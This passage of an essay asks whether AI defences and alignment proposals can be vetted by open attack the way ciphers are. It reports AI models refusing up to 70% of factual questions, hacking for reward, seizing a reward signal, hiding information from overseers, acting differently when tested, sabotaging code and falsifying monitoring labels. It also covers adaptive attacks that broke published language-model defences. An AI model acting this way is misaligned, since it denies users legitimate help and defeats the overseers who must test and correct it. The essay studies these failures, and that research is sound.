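if the number of polynomials stays the same. With logarithms to base 2 and n = 256, the value in both standards, this is 2^(64c). Doubling n to 512 gives 2^(81c), so the security level rises by only about 27%. Against an attack whose cost grows exponentially with n, it would double.

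The constant c makes the attack useless at present. CIRG described the number of quantum operations it needs as "galactic", far above 2^1000 for even the smallest versions of the two standards. By the rough formula above, c must be more than 15. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations and are still impractical, so the new one does not break either standard. (NPR gave 2^1000 as the number of qubits required, but CIRG was counting operations.) If someone reduced c to 1, the formula would give 2^64, so cryptographers have reason to keep working on the attack. CIRG expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will ever threaten the standards.

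Anthropic said that the result slightly lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Its other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower and need larger keys. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, had long asked why NIST did not accept the larger keys. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), he argued that if the result was correct, nobody could still consider the structured problems hard for a quantum computer. Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency company, called the papers a "nothingburger". Mumtaz was judging the immediate danger, and Aaronson, whose argument was about the theory, agreed that there was none.

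CIRG advised users to continue moving to post-quantum schemes, choose the highest security level they can support, and make their systems easy to update. It also recommended combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. Ivezic had pointed out that the usual combination of ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve scheme would not protect against a quantum attack on lattices, because any quantum computer able to run such an attack could also break the elliptic curve. For that protection, users would have to pair ML-KEM with another post-quantum scheme, such as HQC. CIRG urged NIST to standardise more such alternatives, even slower ones.

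### Two weeks of rumours

News of the result spread while the reviewers were still keeping it confidential. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’* reported talk of three breakthroughs, against factoring, elliptic curves and structured lattices. Anthropic's papers contained only the one against structured lattices.

On 29 November Steve Weis of Anthropic posted a link to CIRG's website, which had no assessment on it yet. Readers took the group's existence as a sign of disaster, and Weis had to explain that he was not announcing anything. Charles Hoskinson, whom Anthropic had briefed, published a hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then used AI models to guess titles until one produced the same hash, which was possible because even a sound hash function cannot hide a text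 that people can guess.

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, told the public before the release that it did not threaten major cryptocurrencies. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he later asked why Anthropic had left such reassurance to people like him and allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". Experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Aaronson did not understand why Anthropic had not simply released the paper once rumours began. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, Knodel (2026) put more of the blame on commentators who would not wait, though she found it ironic that the announcement of a group meant to calm people had alarmed them.

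Advance review gave readers an expert estimate, on the day of publication, of the resources the attack would need. But companies delay disclosure mainly so that users can repair their systems first, and here users had nothing to repair. Once the reviewers had established that the attack needed far too many resources to be practical, Anthropic could have said that it affected no deployed system and did not concern RSA. Simon had discussed his work privately with several experts, but volunteers found the fatal error only after he posted the draft. They found it, and the one in Chen's paper, in less time than CIRG's members had to review Anthropic's results.

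### What remained unchecked

*AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that no human mathematician had independently checked the proofs when the papers came out. Anthropic published Lean versions, but it said only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers. CIRG also used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate the computing resources it needs, and called its assessment initial. Some of CIRG's members, including Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Chris Peikert, have spent much of their careers on lattices. They have the knowledge and a motive to find errors in the attack, but also a reason to hope that it needs a lot of computing, so other people should repeat the estimate.

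NIST had made no statement by 1 December. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) expected experts to need weeks or months to work out what the result meant for the standards, and told people already using those standards to do nothing for now. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that by 3 December Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies had joined the NSA in urging a fast move to post-quantum schemes.

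Their advice does not depend on whether the proofs are right. If the proofs are wrong, ML-KEM is as strong as people thought before, and if they are right, the attack still needs far too much computing power to run. In both cases, breaking RSA would take a much smaller quantum computer than breaking ML-KEM. Whether the proofs are right matters more to NIST, which has to decide how much speed to give up for schemes that do not rely on structured lattices.

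## Do the authors of AI defences overrate them in the same way?

Image classifiers are programs that decide what a picture shows. Someone can make such a program mistake a cat for a lorry by altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. For years, designers have claimed to have defences against these examples, and outsiders have then attacked the defences. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports that hundreds of defences have been proposed but only a handful worked as well as claimed.

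### Why a weak test flatters a defence

Researchers who propose a defence usually state how far an attacker may change a picture. In many papers, the limit for each colour value is eight steps on a scale of 256. The researchers then report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right under attack.

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each can take 17 settings, the attacker can choose among

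17^3072, or about 10^3780,

versions of one picture. Nobody can check them all, so researchers run a program that searches for a version that fools the classifier. If the program finds none, they count the picture as safe. Reported robust accuracy is therefore the share of pictures on which one particular search failed, and the true figure can only be the same or lower.

Random testing is no substitute for a good search. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

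Programs that search for pictures that fool ordinary classifiers depend on how those classifiers behave. A defence can change that behaviour enough to make the search fail, even though such pictures still exist. Carlini and colleagues therefore told authors to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows everything about the defence except replaceable secrets such as keys. They also told authors to use adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the specific defence being tested, and to try as hard as they can to show that their own defence fails.

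### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The papers presenting them claimed that all nine resisted fully informed attackers, but gave no mathematical guarantees. Seven of the defences relied on obstructing the programs usually used to search for attacks. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the limits stated in the original papers.

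One team had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. (In fairness, the authors of another of the seven said they had never intended their method as a defence, only as a way to study adversarial examples.)

The claims for the other two defences held up. Both used adversarial training, in which developers alter pictures during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. The version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues kept an accuracy of 47%. The other team had tested its classifier against a strong attack and claimed an accuracy of only about 15%.

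Seven of the nine defences failed, compared with five of the fifteen AES candidates. Nine is a small sample, but these defences had already passed peer review.

### Thirteen defences whose authors had tried to break them

Those authors might simply not have known how to test a defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost nobody used adaptive attacks for this in 2017, but nearly everyone did by 2020. They selected thirteen defences from recent leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and got past all of them. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the results, and the other did not reply.

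| Defence | Outside attack | Accuracy its authors reported | Accuracy after outside attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding colours, with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning up the picture with a second AI model | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Resizing and padding the picture at random | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Combining classifiers through an error-correcting code | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Training several classifiers to differ | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
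| Keeping only the strongest signals, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Blending the picture with others | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Adding detectors trained on altered pictures | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

(The pictures and permitted changes vary, so the rows do not rank the defences.)

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. Some authors had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence, and others had stopped their search too soon. The last defence in the table seemed to have been tested properly, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to survive, but its authors had given their attack a slightly wrong goal.

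Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences for variety, so the failure of all thirteen does not give a failure rate for the whole field. But they chose them before knowing the results and reported every case, so their study is strong evidence that authors can sincerely try to break their own defence and still overrate it. Besides having the habits that lead people to choose easy tests, an author who attacks his own work decides when to stop and hopes that the attack will fail.

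### Shared tests

Researchers responded by developing standard tests that didn't rely on authors to design their own attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no adjustment. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but one case, a version that used slightly more computation found lower accuracy than the authors had reported, and for 13 classifiers the accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower. The authors' own tests had therefore been weaker than a general-purpose test that wasn't adapted to their defences.

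AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). The leaderboard listed more than 120 classifiers, and readers could compare defences without relying on each author's choice of attack.

A fixed test can still miss weaknesses. Croce and Hein offered theirs, AutoAttack, only as a minimum. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack had been used on four of the thirteen defences they examined, and it only partly defeated two that they broke completely.

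Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence was merely confusing the search, and warned that the signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that other researchers began treating the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Similarly, a scheme can show none of Schneier's signs of snake oil and still be insecure.

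Zimmermann and colleagues devised a way to check whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defence. They slightly modify the defended classifier so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example, then run the attack from the defence's original evaluation. If the attack misses these examples, it is too weak to show anything about the original classifier. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this test. The test gives some idea of how likely the original attack was to find a flaw, which cipher designers seldom know about their own attacks.

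Recent work suggests that practice has improved unevenly. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes standard procedures for image classifiers but notes that results still depend heavily on how an attack is configured and programmed. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues criticise unverified programs and unequal computing budgets, and they rank attack programs under the same conditions so that researchers can choose a good one.

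Researchers in neighbouring areas have repeated the old mistakes. Some defences are meant to stop people from reconstructing a model's private training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that researchers had kept testing these defences with fixed attacks, and so had substantially underestimated how much data leaks. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports a similar oversight in layered defences for AI systems that look up documents before answering.

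In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past twelve published language-model defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them. They think adaptive testing is worse in this area than it was in research on adversarial examples a decade earlier.

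### Differences from cryptography

The AES teams knew in advance what would count as a break, whereas designers of AI defences choose their own images, limits and attacks. These designers also have no equivalent of a longer key. Athalye and colleagues say that a classifier is no more robust if fooling it takes ten seconds instead of one. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs could overcome it in a day.

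AI defences also fail by degrees, which makes them easier to keep arguing for than Magenta was. When accuracy falls from 55% to 37%, the designers can say that their defence still works, only less well. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know the classifier's accuracy without the defence. The classifier behind the picture-blending defence scored 42.5% alone and 43.9% with the defence, so blending added almost nothing.

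Authors can also revise their claims after someone breaks their defence. A leading computer-security conference accepted the SABRE defence in 2024. Its authors reported that accuracy on one speech task rose from about 84% to 96% under attack, which should have made reviewers suspicious. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) corrected one line of their test program, and SABRE's robust accuracy fell to zero. The authors released three more versions, and he broke each with an equally small change. They had told him that a step missing from the paper was a necessary part of the defence, but they then removed it and said that the new version matched their original experiments.

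NIST let competitors change their schemes only at set times, but authors can keep changing their program after a conference accepts their paper.

Outsiders have little reason to keep checking. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers usually don't regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so attackers wait until they can break eight or ten at once. By contrast, breaking a single AES candidate was worth a cryptographer's time. Even running an AI defence can be hard. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with published code, but got the code from only 46 to work.

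Most of the outside attacks described here come from a small group, and Carlini took part in nearly all of them. A defence may remain unbroken because nobody in that group has looked at it. AI models could test some of the defences the group hasn't examined. In early 2025 the best agent that Carlini and colleagues tested succeeded against only 21% of real defences, but the model that attacked HAWK came more than a year later.

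### Partial defences

Defenders of this research can reply that a safeguard need not stop everyone to be useful. A spam filter that blocks most careless senders is worth having even if an expert could get past it. Tramèr and colleagues do not claim that the ideas behind the thirteen defences are worthless. In most of these studies the attacker knows the classifier in full, whereas many real attackers can only submit inputs and see the answers. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) treats it as an open question whether defences that fail against fully informed attackers hold against these more limited ones.

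The value of a partial defence depends on how often an attacker can try. Suppose it stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent. Someone who makes 100 attempts will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

The attacker may never get that far if each failure loses him an account or alerts a guard. Without such consequences, the defence only delays him.

Combining partial defences may not help much. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that combinations were not significantly stronger than their individual parts against an attacker who adapted to them. A combination can even be weaker than one of its parts. Adversarial training left an accuracy of 47% on its own, but only 30% when combined with colour recoding.

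Adversarial training has the best record of the partial defences. However, *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that robust classifiers still make substantially more mistakes than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures, although the gap has narrowed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that the method scales poorly to larger models and does not carry over to other kinds of alteration.

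### Defences with guarantees

Some defences come with a proof that no sufficiently small change can alter the classifier's answer. In the best-known method, randomised smoothing, the computer adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

r = σ × Φ^(−1)(p)

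can overturn it. Here Φ^(−1)(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p. The distance r is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, r is about 0.58. If a change of that size is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small photograph, each value moves by fewer than three steps out of 256, while many of the attacks above could move each value by eight. More noise would extend the guarantee but make the copies harder to classify. The method is also slow, because the computer has to classify many copies to estimate p.

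*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that such guarantees typically cover only changes too small for people to notice, and that no current defence combines a proof with practical protection for large models. The proof does rule out attacks nobody has thought of, as long as they stay within r. Like DFC's proof, it doesn't cover an attacker who goes outside its model.

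## Can alignment proposals be vetted by open attack, as ciphers are?

An alignment proposal is a method for making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. This is more ambitious than protecting a finished program from outsiders, as defences against adversarial examples do. One simple proposal is to have people rate a model's answers and train the model to give answers that they rate highly. By Schneier's maxim, a designer who looks for flaws in such a method and finds none has shown very little. Several writers on AI safety therefore want researchers to let other people attack their proposals, as cryptographers do.

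### The argument for copying cryptographers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, makes the comparison at length in Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, quoting both Schneier and Zimmermann. He thinks a programmer who invents the repeating XOR cipher imagines an attacker who sees gibberish and gives up, and that people who propose ways to control AI similarly imagine a system that stops looking for better ways to reach its goal.

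Yudkowsky's example comes from a talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that a machine rewarded for compressing its sensory data ever more tightly would do science and create art. According to Yudkowsky, the machine could earn the reward more easily by building a device that encrypts a long string of zeros and later reveals the key. If the string fills a gigabyte, the machine at first needs about a gigabyte to store the ciphertext, because it looks random. Once it has the key, it needs only a few dozen bytes to record the key and the fact that the message was all zeros. No painting or physical theory would improve compression nearly as much. Yudkowsky suspects that Schmidhuber's mind was reluctant to search for an option that would spoil his idea.

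He also compares the logic of the two tasks. An engineer has to find one bridge design that stays up, whereas a cryptographer has to find a design that withstands every possible attack. Alignment resembles cryptography in this respect because a powerful system searches for whatever action scores best by its own standard, so a proposal works only if no harmful action scores higher than the intended one.

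Yudkowsky therefore tells researchers to presume that each new idea is flawed, and to state it mathematically where they can, so that nobody can dispute a flaw once it is found. Marcus Hutter did this with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises a numerical reward. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would train it by controlling its reward. His student Nick Hay noticed that AIXI would earn more by seizing control of the reward signal. Hutter could not reply that he had meant something else, because he had defined AIXI exactly.

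*Security Mindset*, by a practitioner who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, gives similar advice. The writer used to ask programmers to think of at least three ways to abuse every new feature. One organisation received a report of the same flaw every year because it kept blocking the latest attack instead of fixing the cause. The writer doubts that more than a few substantial programs could survive a year of offering a million dollars to anyone who found a flaw.

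This experience is evidence that outside attack can find flaws in software, but it is weaker evidence about alignment, where the writer admits to relying on intuition. Programmers learned to fix common flaws only after seeing many real examples of each, and the writer expects alignment researchers to have far fewer.

### Builder and breaker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit, has come closest to vetting alignment proposals this way. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how ARC attacks its own ideas for getting a model to report what it knows.

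Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show if the system takes a given series of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond while a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of it. The predictor could not forecast that picture correctly without somehow representing the screen, so its calculations contain the truth about what happened. The researchers want to train a second part, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

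"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses a game to test each idea. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a case in which it might fail. The builder explains what an honest reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce. The builder can reply that the case is inconsistent or that training would find the honest reporter. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new method; otherwise, the breaker needs a new case.

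In one round, the builder suggests training the reporter only on easy cases. In these cases a weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything it does and label each case with the right answer. The builder hopes that the reporter will also give true answers about plans that people cannot follow.

The breaker supposes that the predictor and people describe the world in different terms. The predictor might track what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks about where the diamond is. An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, would find the diamond in the predictor's description of those points and state its location in the person's terms. The breaker's bad reporter, the human simulator, instead answers with what a person would conclude from watching the video.

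If people label 10,000 easy cases without a mistake, both reporters match every label, so the labels do not favour the honest one. If people get 50 labels wrong, the human simulator copies their mistakes and still scores 10,000, while the direct translator scores 9,950, so training would favour the human simulator. When a stronger AI later finds a plan that fools people, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe. The builder cannot show that training would avoid this reporter, so the breaker wins. Wason's student had the same difficulty, because her sets of numbers fitted both her rule and his.

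The builder next suggests that a human operator run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and supply the labels himself. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that people could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that copies the observer now gets the answer wrong in training. But the breaker can describe a reporter that checks all 100. That reporter passes every training case and still fails when the AI exploits a fact of physics that no human understands.

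The breaker must show that in some possible case, however unlikely, the model understands the question and has the information to answer it correctly, but gives a clearly wrong answer. Academic cryptographers are similarly strict when they count an attack that takes 2^97 operations as a break. They can check the number of operations, but the players of ARC's game have to agree on whether a described case makes sense. In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues also played both roles, so any method that survived would have been tested only by its own designers.

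### The 2022 prize

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited outsiders to play the builder, offering between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training method that overcame every counterexample ARC had published. An entry that did not solve the whole problem could still win if ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals by mid-February 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave 24 other proposals $1,000 each, a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, and ARC published counterexamples to all the main kinds of proposal.

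Sixteen of the winners had the same basic idea, to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task. A true account of the vault should be more useful than an account of what people believe. ARC answered that a reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words. Entrants proposed to remove this freedom by limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. ARC then described a reporter that hides information in details people cannot check.

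Sam Marks won a prize for a different idea, penalising sudden jumps in a reporter's answers. Suppose a thief covers the camera with a screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until at the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The events in the room have hardly changed since the ninth attempt, so an honest reporter's answers should hardly change either, but a human simulator would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny change that reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would have to jump too.

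ARC met several of the conditions for an informative prize. It published the problem and the known attacks, answered questions, and paid for partial progress. But outsiders submitted designs for ARC to attack, whereas in a cipher contest they attack the organiser's design. ARC also judged the results, and it admits to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Nobody can check a counterexample by running it, whereas people could check a key that Castryck and Decru's program recovered.

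Some counterexamples were also weaker than others. ARC writes that defeating the sixteen similar proposals took "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world", and it was not sure that its counterexample to another winning idea was computationally possible. The contest therefore showed that nobody had a method that works in every conceivable case, but left open how often the methods would fail in practice.

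ARC was surprised by how many entrants proposed the same approaches, most of which it had already considered. The 197 entries therefore contained far fewer independent ideas. All the entrants had studied ARC's report, which may have steered them towards those approaches, but Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes as one another without such guidance.

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards a solution or understand clearly why the problem is hard. ARC later turned to a related plan to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does and use the explanation to predict its behaviour in new situations. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, gives the plan about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete. He is less confident in the plan than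 Babbage was in his cipher, but he is still a designer judging his own work.

### An alignment proposal in an AES-style competition

Suppose a team proposes a method called cross-questioning. During training, developers ask a model about each of its actions in many ways and penalise contradictions. The team claims that the finished model will always answer truthfully about what it has done. A public agency invites rival proposals, following NIST's procedure for AES.

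The team can meet the first requirements by publishing a full description and a reference program, and by explaining how the method deals with known failures. ARC's contest rules list nine properties of a hard case, which could serve as the known attacks.

The agency then has to define a break, and the procedure stalls at this step. NIST could compare an attack with the work needed to try every key, but cross-questioning has no such benchmark. If a model gives one false answer in a million, critics could call it a break and the team could call it an honest mistake. A similar disagreement arose when Christiano put the chance that existing methods "break down" before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%. A reader objected that the methods already fail, since current models do not do what people intend. Christiano replied that he meant only that developers could no longer get competitive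 work out of an AI without it taking over.

The agency could adopt ARC's three conditions for a counterexample, which exclude honest mistakes. It could also plant hidden goals in models and score cross-questioning by how many it reveals. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, succeeded. The fourth team could only converse with the model and failed. However, a goal that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that emerges by accident.

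Attackers would next need a model to attack, but the team's most important claim is about models that do not exist yet. Testing a weaker model is like attacking a cipher with fewer rounds, but the results are a less reliable guide to the full version. Ten rounds of AES repeat the same operations as seven, so cryptanalysts can calculate how much harder an attack becomes as rounds are added. The human simulator, by contrast, answers perfectly as long as people understand what is happening and fails once they don't.

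A cipher encrypts a cryptanalyst's messages exactly as it encrypts a customer's, but a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Christiano writes that AI systems are already aware when people are evaluating them. If a model gave false answers 0.3% of the time, there would be only about a 5% chance that 1,000 random tests would find none. That calculation doesn't hold if the model can tell tests from real use and answers truthfully only in tests.

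Researchers can reduce this problem by testing a method on a series of increasingly capable models and looking for a trend. Christiano thinks nothing conceptually surprising has to change between a model that tries to hack the company Hugging Face to earn reward and one that would try to take over the US government. If so, today's failures show what kind of failure to expect. They do not show how capable a model must be before a safeguard stops working, and Christiano says nobody has any idea when that will happen.

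NIST also let teams change their ciphers only between rounds, whereas developers produce a different model with every training run. An attack on last year's model may not work on this year's, and a clean result won't carry over either. The agency could freeze the training method instead of the model. Outsiders would use it to train several models of different sizes on different data, and repeat the tests for each new release. That costs much more than checking a cipher once, and a developer who adjusted the method for a particular model would weaken the evidence.

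The agency would have no trouble finding entrants, since ARC received 197 proposals and NIST only 15 ciphers, but it would have more trouble finding attackers. ARC paid every entry that met its standard, so entrants gained nothing by breaking one another's proposals, whereas NIST's competitors had a reason to attack because they knew that only one or two ciphers would win. The agency could create similar rivalry by limiting the number of prizes or by persuading a large developer to adopt the winning method. It could also pay for counterexamples, as ARC offered to do. AI models could help attack the proposals, as they have helped in cryptanalysis.

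AI developers cannot publish as much as cryptographers, who can reveal everything except the keys. Developers keep the weights of their best models secret to protect their investment and because anyone who had the weights could train the safeguards away. A published attack might also help criminals before developers could respond, or it might enter the next model's training data and make the test unreliable. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers should not share every discovery about building advanced AI, but he thinks they should submit safety proposals to outside experts.

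A sensible compromise is to vet the method and the model separately. The team could publish the cross-questioning method in full and demonstrate it on a model that anyone can download. A smaller group could test the secret models and publish its findings once the developers had fixed the flaws. The public would have to trust that group, much as it had to trust the panel that examined Skipjack.

Finally, the agency may not have enough time. NIST took almost five years from its first announcement to the AES standard. Christiano expects that if existing methods fail, people could probably delay uncontrollable AI by months or years rather than decades, and he thinks even a four-year delay would be very hard to achieve. Some vetting can begin before the dangerous models exist, because a breaker can attack a proposal on paper. HAWK's history also suggests that the effort behind the attacks matters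 more than the time they take. But more effort can make up for less time only with attacks that people can try now, and some attacks on cross-questioning will need a model that nobody has built.

### Is computer security the wrong comparison?

Other researchers think alignment should not borrow its standards from cryptography at all. Pope (2023) argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that machine learning differs too much from computer security for intuitions from security to carry over. Developers can swap neighbouring layers of a neural network, join parts of separately trained models, or double a model's size, and the result usually still works. Rearranging the steps of a cryptographic protocol would probably produce nonsense or a serious security flaw.

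These examples show that a model's abilities survive careless changes, but they are weaker evidence that those abilities would survive changes chosen to cause harm. Image classifiers also tolerate random noise, yet adversarial examples still fool them. Carlini makes this comparison in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers. He says that models look aligned when people examine them naturally, but people want them to be aligned in the worst case.

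Pope mainly objects that nobody is trying to defeat an alignment method during training. Attackers will study a security product that blocks 99% of new attacks and soon get past it nearly every time, but the training process will not adapt to defeat a method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time. He considers such a method "very close to a full alignment solution". He adds that no human is perfectly robust either, because torture or starvation could make anyone behave badly. He thinks it matters more that people try to avoid such situations, and that models can learn to do the same.

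The strength of this argument depends on how often developers use the method and how much damage a failure does. If developers do 100 independent training runs, each with a 99% chance of success, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. Society could tolerate that if a bad model were merely unhelpful and its developers could retrain it, but not if a single failure were irreversible. Pope grants that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but says this possibility does not make today's training adversarial.

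*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* answers that a conflict can arise without malice. Suppose a developer's safety measures rest on a false assumption, for example that the model cannot alter its own reward. A sufficiently capable model can learn that the assumption is false, and training rewards it for acting on what is true, while the developer wants it to act as though the assumption held. The human simulator is another example, since training may select it simply because it matches the labels.

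Pope and Nora Belrose later argued in *AI is easy to control* that developers have an advantage over parents and teachers because they can inspect and adjust every number in a model. *quick takes on ai is easy to control* replies that having the weights is very different from understanding them, and that researchers may not understand them in time. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, objects that most of the essay would not apply if developers trained future AI differently from today's language models.

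Pope is also right that pessimists can be mistaken. Experts in learning theory once had good theoretical reasons to expect that very large neural networks would memorise their training data and learn nothing general, but the networks worked anyway. If researchers presume that every proposal fails, they may discard good ones because of a clever story. Cryptographers limit this danger by giving credit for attacks that others can check. Yudkowsky asks for something similar when he says experts should have found flaws that are "decisively demonstrable and not just verbally arguable".

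Cryptographers require a cipher to resist every feasible attack because real enemies will look for its weakest point. Pope gives good reasons to doubt that every alignment method must meet that standard. But Schneier's maxim does not depend on an enemy, and proposers are no better at finding their own mistakes if Pope is right, so even a researcher who agrees with him has good reason to let other people look for flaws.

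### Who checks AI developers now?

Outsiders examine AI developers' work in several ways, most of which cover particular models rather than alignment proposals in general. These arrangements differ in who chooses the attackers and who learns what they find.

| Kind of check | Who chooses the attackers | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories testing each other's models | The companies, by agreement | Both companies, then the public |
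| Outside review of a risk report | The developer | The public, except for confidential parts |
| Evaluators embedded in a laboratory | The developer, unless a law or contract says otherwise | The evaluators and the developer, and others if the terms allow it |
| Safety case | Usually the developer | The developer and any regulator |
| European code of practice | The developer, from qualified evaluators | The EU's AI Office, and the public in summary at most |
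| AI models as reviewers | The developer | The developer |

The first arrangement looks most like the AES competition. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were much more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Each company had a commercial reason to look hard for flaws in the other's work. But each also needed the other's consent, and a company that embarrassed its partner could expect to be embarrassed in return or not invited again.

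A company can also test competitors' models without an agreement. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a July 2026 report with four case studies of models from several developers. The models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. Such case studies can prove that a failure happens, just as one attack can prove that a cipher is insecure. Because the testers chose the cases, readers cannot tell from them how often a failure happens or which company's models are safest.

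Anthropic published a report in October 2025 on the risk that its models would sabotage its work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low, but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. The review was more informative than Threema's audits because METR questioned the argument itself. However, Anthropic chose the reviewer and decided what the public could read.

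An embedded evaluator works inside the laboratory and may see unreleased models, training records and internal discussions. He could catch a problem before release and follow changes in the training method between runs. But he depends on the company for access and may come to share its assumptions. The public learns little from his presence unless he can publish his conclusions without the company's approval.

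A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British law requires them for offshore oil platforms, and the UK's AI Security Institute has studied how to write them for AI. A safety case gives attackers a definite claim and a list of assumptions to attack, which most alignment proposals lack. It can also make readers less careful, as OCB2's security proof did.

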